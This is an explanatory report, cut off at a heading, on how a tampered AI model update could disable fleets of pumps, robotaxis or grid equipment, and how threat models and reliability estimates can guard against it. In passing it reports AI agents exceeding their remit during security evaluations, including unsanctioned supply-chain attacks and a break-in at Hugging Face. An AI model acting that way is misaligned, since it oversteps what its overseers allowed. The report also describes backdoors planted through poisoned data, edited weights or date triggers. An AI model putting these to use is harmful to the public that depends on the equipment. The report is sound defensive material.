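# How a compromised AI update could disable many devices at once, and how to prevent it

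## How AI updates reach devices, and why one update can fail them all

Cars, water pumps, grid equipment and factory controllers increasingly run AI models, and the companies that make these machines can replace the models remotely. A *model update* is a new version of such a model, with the code and settings that come with it. Makers use updates to fix faults and add abilities. They usually send the same update to every device of a type, so a mistake in it, or a change that an attacker has slipped into it, reaches all of those devices. The danger is greatest in *AI-controlled infrastructure*, meaning physical services such as power, transport or water in which an AI model's output directly moves or adjusts equipment.

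Suppose a company has sold 10,000 pump controllers to small water utilities. Each runs a model that sets a pump's speed based on water pressure and flow. Because the controllers all run the same software and one company manages them, they form a *fleet*. One evening the company publishes a new version of the model. Between two and four in the morning, the controllers download it through the company's *update channel* (the servers, keys and network links through which a maker changes devices in the field). They check that the company approved the file, install it and restart. When people get up at six, the new model misclassifies the normal rise in demand as a burst pipe and slows the pumps, so pressure drops in every town at once.

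The pumps are intact, but all 10,000 devices have failed for one shared reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each controller independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given night. About ten would fail, and the chance of losing all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −30,000, which is effectively zero. If instead one update in a thousand disables every controller, the chance of losing the whole fleet on an update night is one in a thousand.

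The effect at the tap would look the same whether the company made a mistake or an intruder altered the model before release. An intruder's change would be a *supply-chain compromise*, an attack that alters a product through a trusted supplier before the user receives it. Some of the same defences would have helped in both cases. The company could have sent the new version to 100 controllers first (a *staged rollout*), or returned the fleet to the previous version (a *rollback*). A plain pressure switch that keeps the pump above a minimum speed, regardless of the model's output, would be an *independent safety layer*, and a hand switch at the pumping station would be a *manual override*. The utilities would also need to know the pump's *safe state*, the condition in which it does least harm when nobody can trust its controller. For a water pump, that is probably a steady, moderate speed rather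 than off.

### From training data to a moving machine

An update begins as data, such as months of pressure and flow readings for the pump company or recordings of driving for a maker of self-driving cars. Training software adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model's outputs fit the data well. An engineer who opens the finished file sees only those numbers. A reviewer can often work out what a changed line of code does by reading it, but can't do the same with a changed weight, so an attacker might hide a *backdoor* there. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Attackers could also target the computers that hold the weights. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported on research, rather than an actual attack, that found compromising any one component of the hardware beneath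 AI systems could let an attacker change a model's weights.

Engineers then package the model. They often shrink it to suit a small processor, add the code that runs it and give the bundle a version number. Next, *signing* software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and attaches a cryptographic signature that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce. According to *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), checking the signature confirms that the bytes come from an authorised publisher and have not changed since signing. But a package that was already bad when the maker signed it also carries a genuine signature, as in the pump example.

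An old package with a known flaw may also carry a genuine signature. The design in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* therefore has devices also check sequence numbers and expiry dates, and refuse a correctly signed package that is out of date. The paper applies these checks to bundles of reference documents, but the same reasoning applies to model files.

Updates can reach devices with very little human attention. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026) describes a design for mobile-network equipment in which the cloud sends out a notice of each new model version. After every request the model handles, a program called the update agent checks for a newer version and determines whether to switch immediately or wait. Nobody at the site has to approve the change. Devices cut off from the internet can still receive the same update,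 because staff can carry the package to them on a drive.

Once the model is installed, a controller turns its output into a command, such as a motor speed, valve position or steering angle. Whereas a person can disregard a chatbot's faulty text, an error here becomes physical movement, sometimes before anyone has seen the error.

### What arrives besides the weights

An AI update can include more than the model's weights. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers IoT Greengrass, a system for running software on remote devices. Greengrass splits an AI deployment into separate components, according to AWS's *Machine learning components*. The model component holds the model, the runtime component contains the script that installs the machine-learning framework, and the inference component contains the code that runs the model. Deploying the inference component automatically installs the other two,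 according to AWS's *Perform machine learning inference*. Operators can also change settings during deployment or pair the existing code with a different model, as AWS's *Customize your machine learning components* explains. A defender would therefore have to inspect both the weights and the code to catch a swapped model as well as an altered installation script.

Attackers already hide malicious code alongside the weights in model files. In November 2026, the security blog malspark scanned the public models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them, and found five malicious model files that users had downloaded 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the harm came from a small script and extra data packed into the file, not from the weights. The files targeted the computers of people who ran them, not physical equipment.

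AI updates can also include maps and operating limits, which can change faster than anything else in the update. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed, but kept driving. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that it changed the maps and weather-related operating limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day, while it was still developing a permanent fix. The speed of this update protected the public, but a harmful map sent the same way could spread just as fast.

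### Where AI controls equipment, and where it only advises

How much harm a bad update can do depends on what the model is connected to. The best public overview is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate. It covers *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical equipment. The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into layers, from the machinery up to the office. Their examples include both potential and established uses, so they show where AI fits but not how common it is. The last column below is an interpretation of their examples.

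| Level | What sits there | Example AI uses | Control or advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Neither |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state | Some direct control |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Advice |
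| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators | Advice |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing data, detecting threats | Mostly advice |

In most of these uses, a person decides whether to act on the model's output. A bad update to an advisory model can still do harm, for instance by raising false alarms at many sites and prompting needless shutdowns, but operators have a chance to question the output. The agencies are warier of AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting such control where no human is in the loop. They also say that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

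Equipment makers are moving the boundary, though. CISA and its partners note that some operational technology (OT) devices now come with AI built in, that some of these may need an internet connection to work, and that buyers should expect more devices that use AI to modify how equipment is controlled. A utility could acquire an AI-controlled device and its update channel through an ordinary equipment purchase.

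Robotaxis are the clearest case of direct control today. The software steers and brakes with no driver on board, and Waymo owns and updates every car in its fleet. The fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

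In the water sector, the public examples of direct AI control come mainly from South Korea. The water company K-water completed a pilot at its Hwaseong purification plant in April 2022, and K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* says the plant "operates autonomously". AI there classifies the incoming raw water and automates the chemical dosing, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*. The city of Daejeon scheduled an AI system that doses coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan announced its own project in April 2026, in Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026). K-water's *Water Supply Business* gives a target of 44 AI-driven plants by 2028. For a defender, the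 number of plants matters less than whether they would share one model, because 44 plants with separately trained and released models would pose a much smaller common-cause risk than 44 plants running the same one.

No comparable public figures seem to exist for AI control in the power sector, but fleets of power equipment are managed remotely, with or without AI. Security researchers found a flaw in the systems behind AP Systems' microinverters, the small units that convert a solar panel's output for household use. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reported that an attacker might have used the flaw to install manipulated firmware (a device's built-in software) or shut down large numbers of units at once. The manufacturer says it has since fixed the problem and given each device its own credentials.

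Standards for all this are at an early stage. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept note for a planned profile, or set of risk-management practices, for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists systems that the profile might cover, including autonomous vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", and optimisation software that degrades gracefully while alerting its supervisors. It identifies fail-safe operation, predictable behaviour and visibility across the AI supply chain as key needs of the sector. The note sets no requirements yet. NIST is still asking industry for current and emerging use cases, which suggests that the US government does not fully know where AI already runs equipment.

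### Accidents, attacks and devices that keep going

A device can fail by stopping or by running but acting wrongly, and an accident or an attack can cause either failure. Stopping is easier to notice but not always safer. A pump that stops leaves people without water, and a robotaxi that stops in a junction blocks it.

A 2025 software update gave all 3,067 of Waymo's driverless vehicles the same fault in how they respond to school buses, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in the United States must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August and deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The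 software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo did not specify in the report whether the change was in a model's weights or in ordinary code.

The cars kept carrying passengers during those weeks, so nothing looked like an outage. The fault appeared only when a car met a school bus in certain circumstances. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those incidents may have involved cars that didn't yet have the fix,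 so they are weak evidence that it failed.

A later Waymo recall, covering 3,871 vehicles, shows how a shared fault can affect several vehicles within a short time. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so a single bad update probably did not cause the problem. But the cars shared a weakness, and several met the condition that exposed it on the same day.

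These accidents are also evidence about attacks, because both can spread through the same update channel. Waymo's faulty release and its repair each reached the whole driverless fleet by remote update, and an intruder who could publish a release would have the same reach. Accidents therefore show how far a change spreads and how long people take to notice it. They probably make defense look easier than it would be against an attacker, who could choose the worst moment, design the fault to escape testing, and interfere with the repair. Waymo still controlled its update channel when it needed to send the fix, but the victim of a supply-chain compromise might not.

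As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a tampered model update that disabled a physical fleet. The closest attack, in Poland on 29 December 2025, involved no AI model. Attackers broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms and, at many of them, loaded corrupted firmware onto the controllers that link a site to the grid operator. The controllers restarted repeatedly. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the operators could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. Some of the controllers had a feature that checks the signature on new firmware, but none of the sites had switched it on.

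The attackers in the Polish case used default passwords to log in to equipment at each farm, rather than going through the manufacturer's update channel. They had to work farm by farm, though they seem to have automated part of the job. An intruder inside a manufacturer's release system would not need to reach each farm separately, because the devices would fetch the altered file themselves.

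## Finding the routes by which an attacker could alter a fleet

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what they could change and what would reveal the change. For a fleet, the most useful part is a short list of the places where one intrusion would reach many devices, because the maker and its customers should protect those first.

Engineers at the company with 10,000 pump controllers could start with the failure they most want to prevent, which is many pumps stopping or running wrongly at the same time, and work backwards from the command that sets a pump's speed. They would then trace the update back through the update server, the signature, the build system (the computers that assemble the package) and any outside software libraries to the training run, which may have started from a model that another organisation had published. An attacker could make a harmful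 change at any of these points.

For each point, the engineers write down who can change it today (including suppliers and contractors), how many controllers would accept the change without a further human decision, how soon they would do so, and which check might detect it. They should also note who controls that check. If one administrator account can both publish an update and silence the alarms, anyone who steals it can send out a malicious update and turn off the alarms that might have detected it.

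Checklists help people think of attacks they would otherwise miss. A common one is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. For the pump company, *spoofing* could be a fake update server, and *tampering* could be a change to the weights. *Repudiation* would mean that nobody could prove who approved a release. *Information disclosure* might be the theft of the model, which would let an attacker practice attacks on a copy. *Denial of service* includes blocking the repair after a bad update, and *elevation of privilege* could be a contractor's account gaining the power to publish updates. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI development.

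Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argue that ordinary security reviews overlook some of an attacker's possible goals for an AI system. Reviewers usually look for ways to gain access, move through a network and steal data. Someone attacking a model may only want to change its outputs, for example by slowing it down, lowering its accuracy or making it raise many false alarms. The pump company could therefore pass a review focused on stolen data and still be open to an attack on its pumps. Smith and Ingram add that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than fooling the model with mathematically designed inputs, which is a reason for the threat model to cover accounts and servers at least as thoroughly as the model itself.

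### Seven points of entry

The table applies the method to the pump company. The entry points mostly follow Smith and Ingram's survey. The number of devices is an estimate for a company that sends one model to every controller at once.

| Entry point | What the attacker alters | Devices it could reach | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or labels, and through them the weights | All 10,000, after the next training run and release | Records of where the data came from; tests for hidden behaviour |
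| Model hub | A published model that the company builds on, or code packed with it | All 10,000, and perhaps other companies' products | Comparing the file with the publisher's original; opening it on an isolated computer |
| Software libraries | Outside code used in training or on the device | All 10,000, after the next build | A fixed list of approved versions and sources |
| Build system | Weights, code or settings during packaging | All 10,000, with a genuine signature | Repeating the build on separate computers and comparing the results |
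| Signing keys | The proof of approval, so that a forged package looks genuine | Every device to which the attacker can deliver a package | Comparing a log of all signatures with the list of planned releases |
| Update server and management network | The version, settings or commands that devices receive | Every connected device, within minutes or hours | Alarms on bulk commands; approval by a second person |
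| The device itself | Software or settings on one controller | One device or site, but many if they share a password | Comparing the installed software with the approved version |

Some of these checks work less well for models than for other software. Repeating a build can expose a file that someone swapped during packaging, but two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence of tampering. An intruder with write access to the right file may also be able to alter a model without retraining it. Smith and Ingram cite an experiment in which researchers edited a face-recognition model's weights directly so that it failed only on particular people.

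The company also has to test the version it ships. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers have built models that behave well until someone compresses them to fit a small processor. Testing the full-size model in the laboratory is therefore not enough if the pumps will run a compressed one.

When a company retrains its model on readings from the field, every connected sensor has a small influence on the next version, so an attacker could tamper with training data even after the devices are deployed. Smith and Ingram warn that someone must monitor this incoming data continuously. Researchers have planted backdoors by altering training examples, but there is no public case of an attacker doing so to a fleet of machines.

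Real incidents are better documented for hubs and libraries. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024. A year later, attackers were still exploiting the same weakness in a common file format. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself during an OpenAI security evaluation, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Attackers may therefore be able to breach a hub as well as upload malicious files to it.

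In late 2022, someone put an impostor package on a public software index, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Installation software selected the impostor automatically, and it copied private files from developers' computers. Smith and Ingram also describe mistakes in the automated build process of TensorFlow, a rival toolkit, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases. Researchers found those mistakes, and Smith and Ingram report no attack that used them. But a pump maker that uses either toolkit depends on build systems it does not run, and should list them.

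### Two attacks through trusted updates

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began with M.E.Doc, tax software that many companies in Ukraine used to prepare and file their accounts. In the spring, intruders took control of the developer's server, from which the program fetched its updates, and added hidden code to at least three releases. On 27 June they used that code to deliver NotPetya, which locked the disks of Windows computers with no practical way to unlock them. NotPetya also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so one machine with M.E.Doc could be enough to bring down a whole company.

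Within hours, NotPetya had spread far beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk later said it had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Staff at the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant measured radiation by hand because the monitoring computers were down. A former White House official put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

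Few of the things that limited the harm were planned. For example, Maersk could rebuild its system of user accounts largely because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana before the attack reached it.

Few of the victims would have listed tax software as a route to a port terminal. The pump company should therefore add its own suppliers' update servers to its list, including those of suppliers whose products run only in the office, and check whether anything on the office network can reach the build system. The self-copying is less relevant to models, because a file of weights cannot copy itself to another network, although code in the same package could.

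The intruders who attacked SolarWinds altered its software one step earlier, in the build system. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their networks. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, installed a program that waited for a build of Orion to start, swapped in an altered source file, and then restored the original. Anyone who read the stored code would have seen nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its own key.

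Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates in the spring of 2020. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then contacted the intruders, who chose a small share of the victims to spy on. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among these targets. The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the attack only in December, when it investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

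The damage was limited because the intruders wanted to read correspondence and needed their victims' computers to keep working. With the same access, they could have tried to disable thousands of networks, and neither the signature nor a review of the stored code would have stopped them. The two-week delay matters for fleets as well, because if the pump company tried a new version on 100 controllers for only a week, it would miss code that waits two weeks to act.

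### Two attacks on equipment in the field

Viasat is a US satellite company whose KA-SAT network provides internet access in Europe. On the evening of 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers tried to log in to the remote-access system of a management centre in Turin. They got in after several failed attempts, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, an account of a 2023 conference talk. About twelve hours after the first attempts, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within some 45 minutes, by Viasat's published timings. If 30,000 modems dropped off in that time, the network lost about eleven every second, too fast for anyone to make a considered decision to stop it once it had begun.

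Accounts differ on how the attackers sent commands to the modems. Viasat wrote in 2022 that they had used legitimate management commands to overwrite key data in the modems' memory, and that it had no evidence of misuse of its normal update process. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, records that the security company SentinelOne argued at the time that a supply-chain attack was more likely. In the 2023 talk, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, and an official of the US National Security Agency said the attackers had entered a server that delivered software updates, according to The Record. The later account probably draws on a longer investigation. A defender can plan for both, because in either version the modems acted on instructions from a trusted server, so the attackers did not have to break into each modem separately.

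Estimates of the number of modems also vary. CCDCOE cites an EU agency's count of at least 27,000, while speakers at the 2023 talk gave 40,000 to 45,000. The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany for several weeks. The turbines could run on their own controls, and their manufacturer, Enercon, said they kept producing power. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

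Viasat had divided its network into sections, which limited the losses to one consumer section of KA-SAT. Viasat reported no effect on its government and airline customers, who used other sections. The attack left the modems' electronics intact, and a factory reset could restore the modems. But resetting tens of thousands of them takes many people, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March. The attackers also flooded the network with traffic during the recovery, so modems that still worked had trouble reconnecting.

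The attackers who damaged controllers at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025 had no central server of this kind. They could reach so many sites partly because the remote-access systems required only a password. CERT Polska, the national computer-emergency team, says companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites. The table lists an attack on the device itself as reaching one controller or one site, but a shared password can extend it to a fleet.

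Small differences between sites protected some of the equipment. The attackers tried and failed to get into operators' computers that had their own administrator passwords, and those computers survived. The attackers' automated script also skipped the rest of a network segment if it failed at one address. The corrupted firmware carried a version number that none of the farms used, so a controller that accepted only versions on its operator's list might have refused it. The controllers also had an unused signature check, but it contained a flaw that let an attacker bypass it.

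The turbines and panels kept generating electricity because they did not need the damaged controllers from minute to minute. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers' access had also put generation at risk, but that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. Much of the protection therefore came from the small size of the target, and the same attack on a larger share of the country's generation might have destabilized the grid.

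On the same day, the attackers tried to destroy files at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. In another example of the management-network route, they used the network's central administration tool to send a destructive program to many computers. This time, security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the program on more than 100 machines. A slightly modified version failed later that day.

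A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the intruders' path back to one of the wind farms. A router at the farm was connected to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator managed, and so was a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. Because the network let any connected device contact any other, the intruders could cross from the wind farm to the plant. CERT Polska found that such configurations were common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. It advises operators to trust these private networks no more than they trust the internet.

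The intruders explored the plant's network for a week. On the morning of 29 December, they put several controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. The staff began repairs at about 7.30, while the intruders were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customer lost heat or power, but the reset erased the controllers' logs, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

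For the pump company, this case adds an entry point missing from the table: any private network that its controllers share with other companies' devices. It also adds a check that takes little effort, which is to report odd failures and compare them across sites. The investigation began only because the plant reported a failure it thought was accidental and CERT Polska knew of similar events that day. If each of 200 water utilities treats an odd pump failure as an isolated fault, nobody will see the pattern.

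### What carries over to AI models

None of the four attacks altered an AI model, but most of the systems the attackers seized also exist in an AI fleet. The pump company has an update server like the one at M.E.Doc's developer, a build system like SolarWinds's, a management network like Viasat's, and controllers at remote sites like those at the Polish farms. An attacker who only wants to stop the pumps could ignore the weights and corrupt any other part of the package. The four cases are therefore direct evidence about that kind of attack, and a reason to protect the ordinary routes first.

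These attacks offer no evidence about poisoned training data, tampered models from a hub or stolen signing keys, because the attackers did not need them. The case for defending those routes rests on weaker evidence, from laboratory experiments and malicious files aimed at developers, but attackers may turn to them as companies close the easier ones.

An altered model would also be harder to recognise afterwards. CERT Polska compared the corrupted firmware from the wind farms with the original and identified the 240 bytes that the attackers had inserted. Comparing two versions of a model would show that weights differ, but legitimate retraining can change nearly all of them. The symptoms might be unclear as well. It is obvious when a modem has stopped working, but a pump that runs a little too slowly on hot afternoons could have a worn part, a bad sensor or a poor setting. Staff at the Polish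 heat plant blamed a contractor for a stopped turbine, so operators could easily explain away a milder fault.

Viasat's attackers had to send their commands on the night they wanted the modems to fail. A backdoor triggered by a date would let an attacker deliver the altered model well before it caused damage. The model could go out in a normal release, pass through every stage of a staged rollout over several weeks, and then malfunction on every device on the same morning. The closest real precedent is the SolarWinds code, which had a two-week delay, although the delay was meant to avoid detection and not to make victims fail together.

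Making a model misbehave in a chosen way is harder than breaking it. The attacker would need to understand the model, the maker's tests and the machinery it controls. Even the Polish attackers, after a week inside the heat plant's network, failed to connect to some motor drives because their information was incomplete. The attack could also fail in some places because of local conditions. For example, a change that slows pumps at a certain pressure would have no effect in a town that never reaches that pressure. An attack through the weights might therefore disable only part of the fleet, whereas a package that fails to start would probably stop every device.

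Recovery could also take longer. The Polish plant reloaded clean backups, and Viasat's distributors handed out working modems. But if the pump company trains each new model from the previous one, an altered version could pass its fault on to its successors. The threat model should therefore record which earlier model and which data went into each release, so that after an attack the company knows how far back it has to go to find a clean version.

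### Who could do this now

Russian state groups are the main suspects in all four attacks. The United States and its allies have formally blamed Russia for NotPetya, SolarWinds and Viasat. In the Polish case, CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of Static Tundra, a group that US authorities link to Russia's security service, the FSB. All four attacks took preparation, in some cases months, but not every part required great skill. Colaluca said that parts of the Viasat attack needed little sophistication and that better basic security could probably have prevented them.

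AI is making the skilled parts of an attack cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of hacking ability. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, it had no weak route deliberately left for the models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

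Some of the test conditions helped the models and others hindered them. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

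Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it is more like the network of a maker of AI devices than that of a wind farm. Because of the setup error, the models began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold in such a company. The result therefore suggests that a current model can often get from that foothold to the build system or the signing keys when nobody is watching. It does not show that the model could stay unnoticed for 15 hours at a company with an alert security team.

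In 2026, the US agency CISA sent teams of its own hackers against two critical-infrastructure organisations and gained control of the main network at both. One organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other detected nothing (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Two organisations are a tiny sample, but they show that the lack of defenders in the British test was not entirely unrealistic.

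AI models have made progress on industrial equipment too, though the public evidence is thinner. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier simulation, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Models still have limits on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges of this kind set by the testing company Irregular, but none in the top "elite" category.

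Not everyone can use these abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to security specialists it has approved, as Thesis9 notes. Such safeguards do much less for models whose weights anyone can download. One of these, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, also completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, as TechInformed reported. Kimi K3 is weaker than the best closed models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser component, it never ran code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20. But if open models continue to trail the best closed ones by months, anyone designing a pump with a fifteen-year service life should assume that attackers will have today's best abilities for nearly all of that time.

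Attackers have already started using AI. CERT Polska thinks that a language model wrote part of a file-destroying program used against a Polish manufacturer on the day of the wind-farm attacks. The code was poor, with nonsensical comments and a method that ran more slowly than the simple one it was meant to improve on. By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers include criminals and state groups. The NCSC said that their tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, but exploit only familiar weaknesses and are conspicuous enough for defenders to detect. It warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

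This evidence suggests that more groups, possibly including criminals who want a ransom, could now stop a fleet with a crude update if the devices' maker has weak passwords, exposed servers or nobody watching its network. A well-hidden change to a model's behaviour, timed to appear on thousands of devices at once, probably still requires a well-funded team with specialists in both AI and the equipment. No public test has measured how much AI would help with that harder task, so defenders should not assume it will stay difficult.

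The threat model should also include the AI agents that the company itself uses. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If the pump company lets a coding agent work in its build system, it should treat the agent as an insider who can do whatever its account allows, and should not give it an account that can both change and approve a release.

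## Estimating how many devices would fail together and what that would do

The pump company's threat model lists the ways an attacker could get in and roughly how many controllers each one could reach. To decide how much protection each route deserves, the company also needs to estimate how many controllers would fail on the worst day and what would happen to the people who depend on them. Makers usually have an average failure rate on hand, but it is a poor guide to both.

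### Two fleets with the same average

If each of the 10,000 controllers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, about 10 fail daily. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 3.2. Most days therefore have between 4 and 16 failures, and a day with 30 or more would happen roughly once in 10,000 years. A crew that can repair 20 controllers a day would rarely fall behind.

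Now suppose the controllers fail only together, because of a shared fault that stops all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still 10 a day, so the two fleets would look identical in a report that gave only the average. But the standard deviation is about 316, and after such a day the same crew would have 500 days of work. The chance of at least one such day within a year is about 31%.

Real fleets have both independent and common-cause failures. Reliability engineers often describe the mix with the *beta factor*, the share of a device's failures that come from common causes. If a device's daily failure probability is 0.001 and the beta factor is 5%, a common-cause failure occurs with probability 0.00005 each day, and each device fails on its own with probability 0.00095.

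The beta factor matters most for backups. Suppose a pumping station has two pumps, each with its own controller, and either pump could supply the town. If each controller had a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day and failures were independent, both would fail on the same day with a probability of one in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, the probability is about 51 in a million, and 50 of those 51 come from the shared cause. Adding a third pump with the same controller would barely reduce the probability that all the pumps fail. Using another maker's controller for the second pump would help far more, as long as the two makers don't rely on the same supplier.

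Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures and from checklists of how similar the devices are and how well they are separated. They can't learn much about rare events from either. If the whole fleet has never failed at once in 1,000 days of operation, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a daily chance of such a failure above about 0.3%. The whole fleet could still fail about once a year on average.

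The simplest version of the method also assumes that a common cause affects every device. But a fault in an AI model may affect only the devices that encounter a certain situation, as when Waymo's cars misjudged school buses and otherwise drove normally.

This method is least useful against an attacker. A failure rate describes faults that occur regardless of the time, but an attacker who controls the update channel can wait for the hottest week of the year. The company also can't use past failures to estimate how likely an attack is. It should therefore assume that an attack has succeeded and estimate how many pumps would fail. If 80% of the 10,000 controllers would install the altered version before anyone stopped it, and 60% of those would meet the condition that makes it misbehave, 4,800 pumps would fail. The company should then work out what losing them would do at the hour of highest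 demand, rather than on an average day.

### From devices to megawatts

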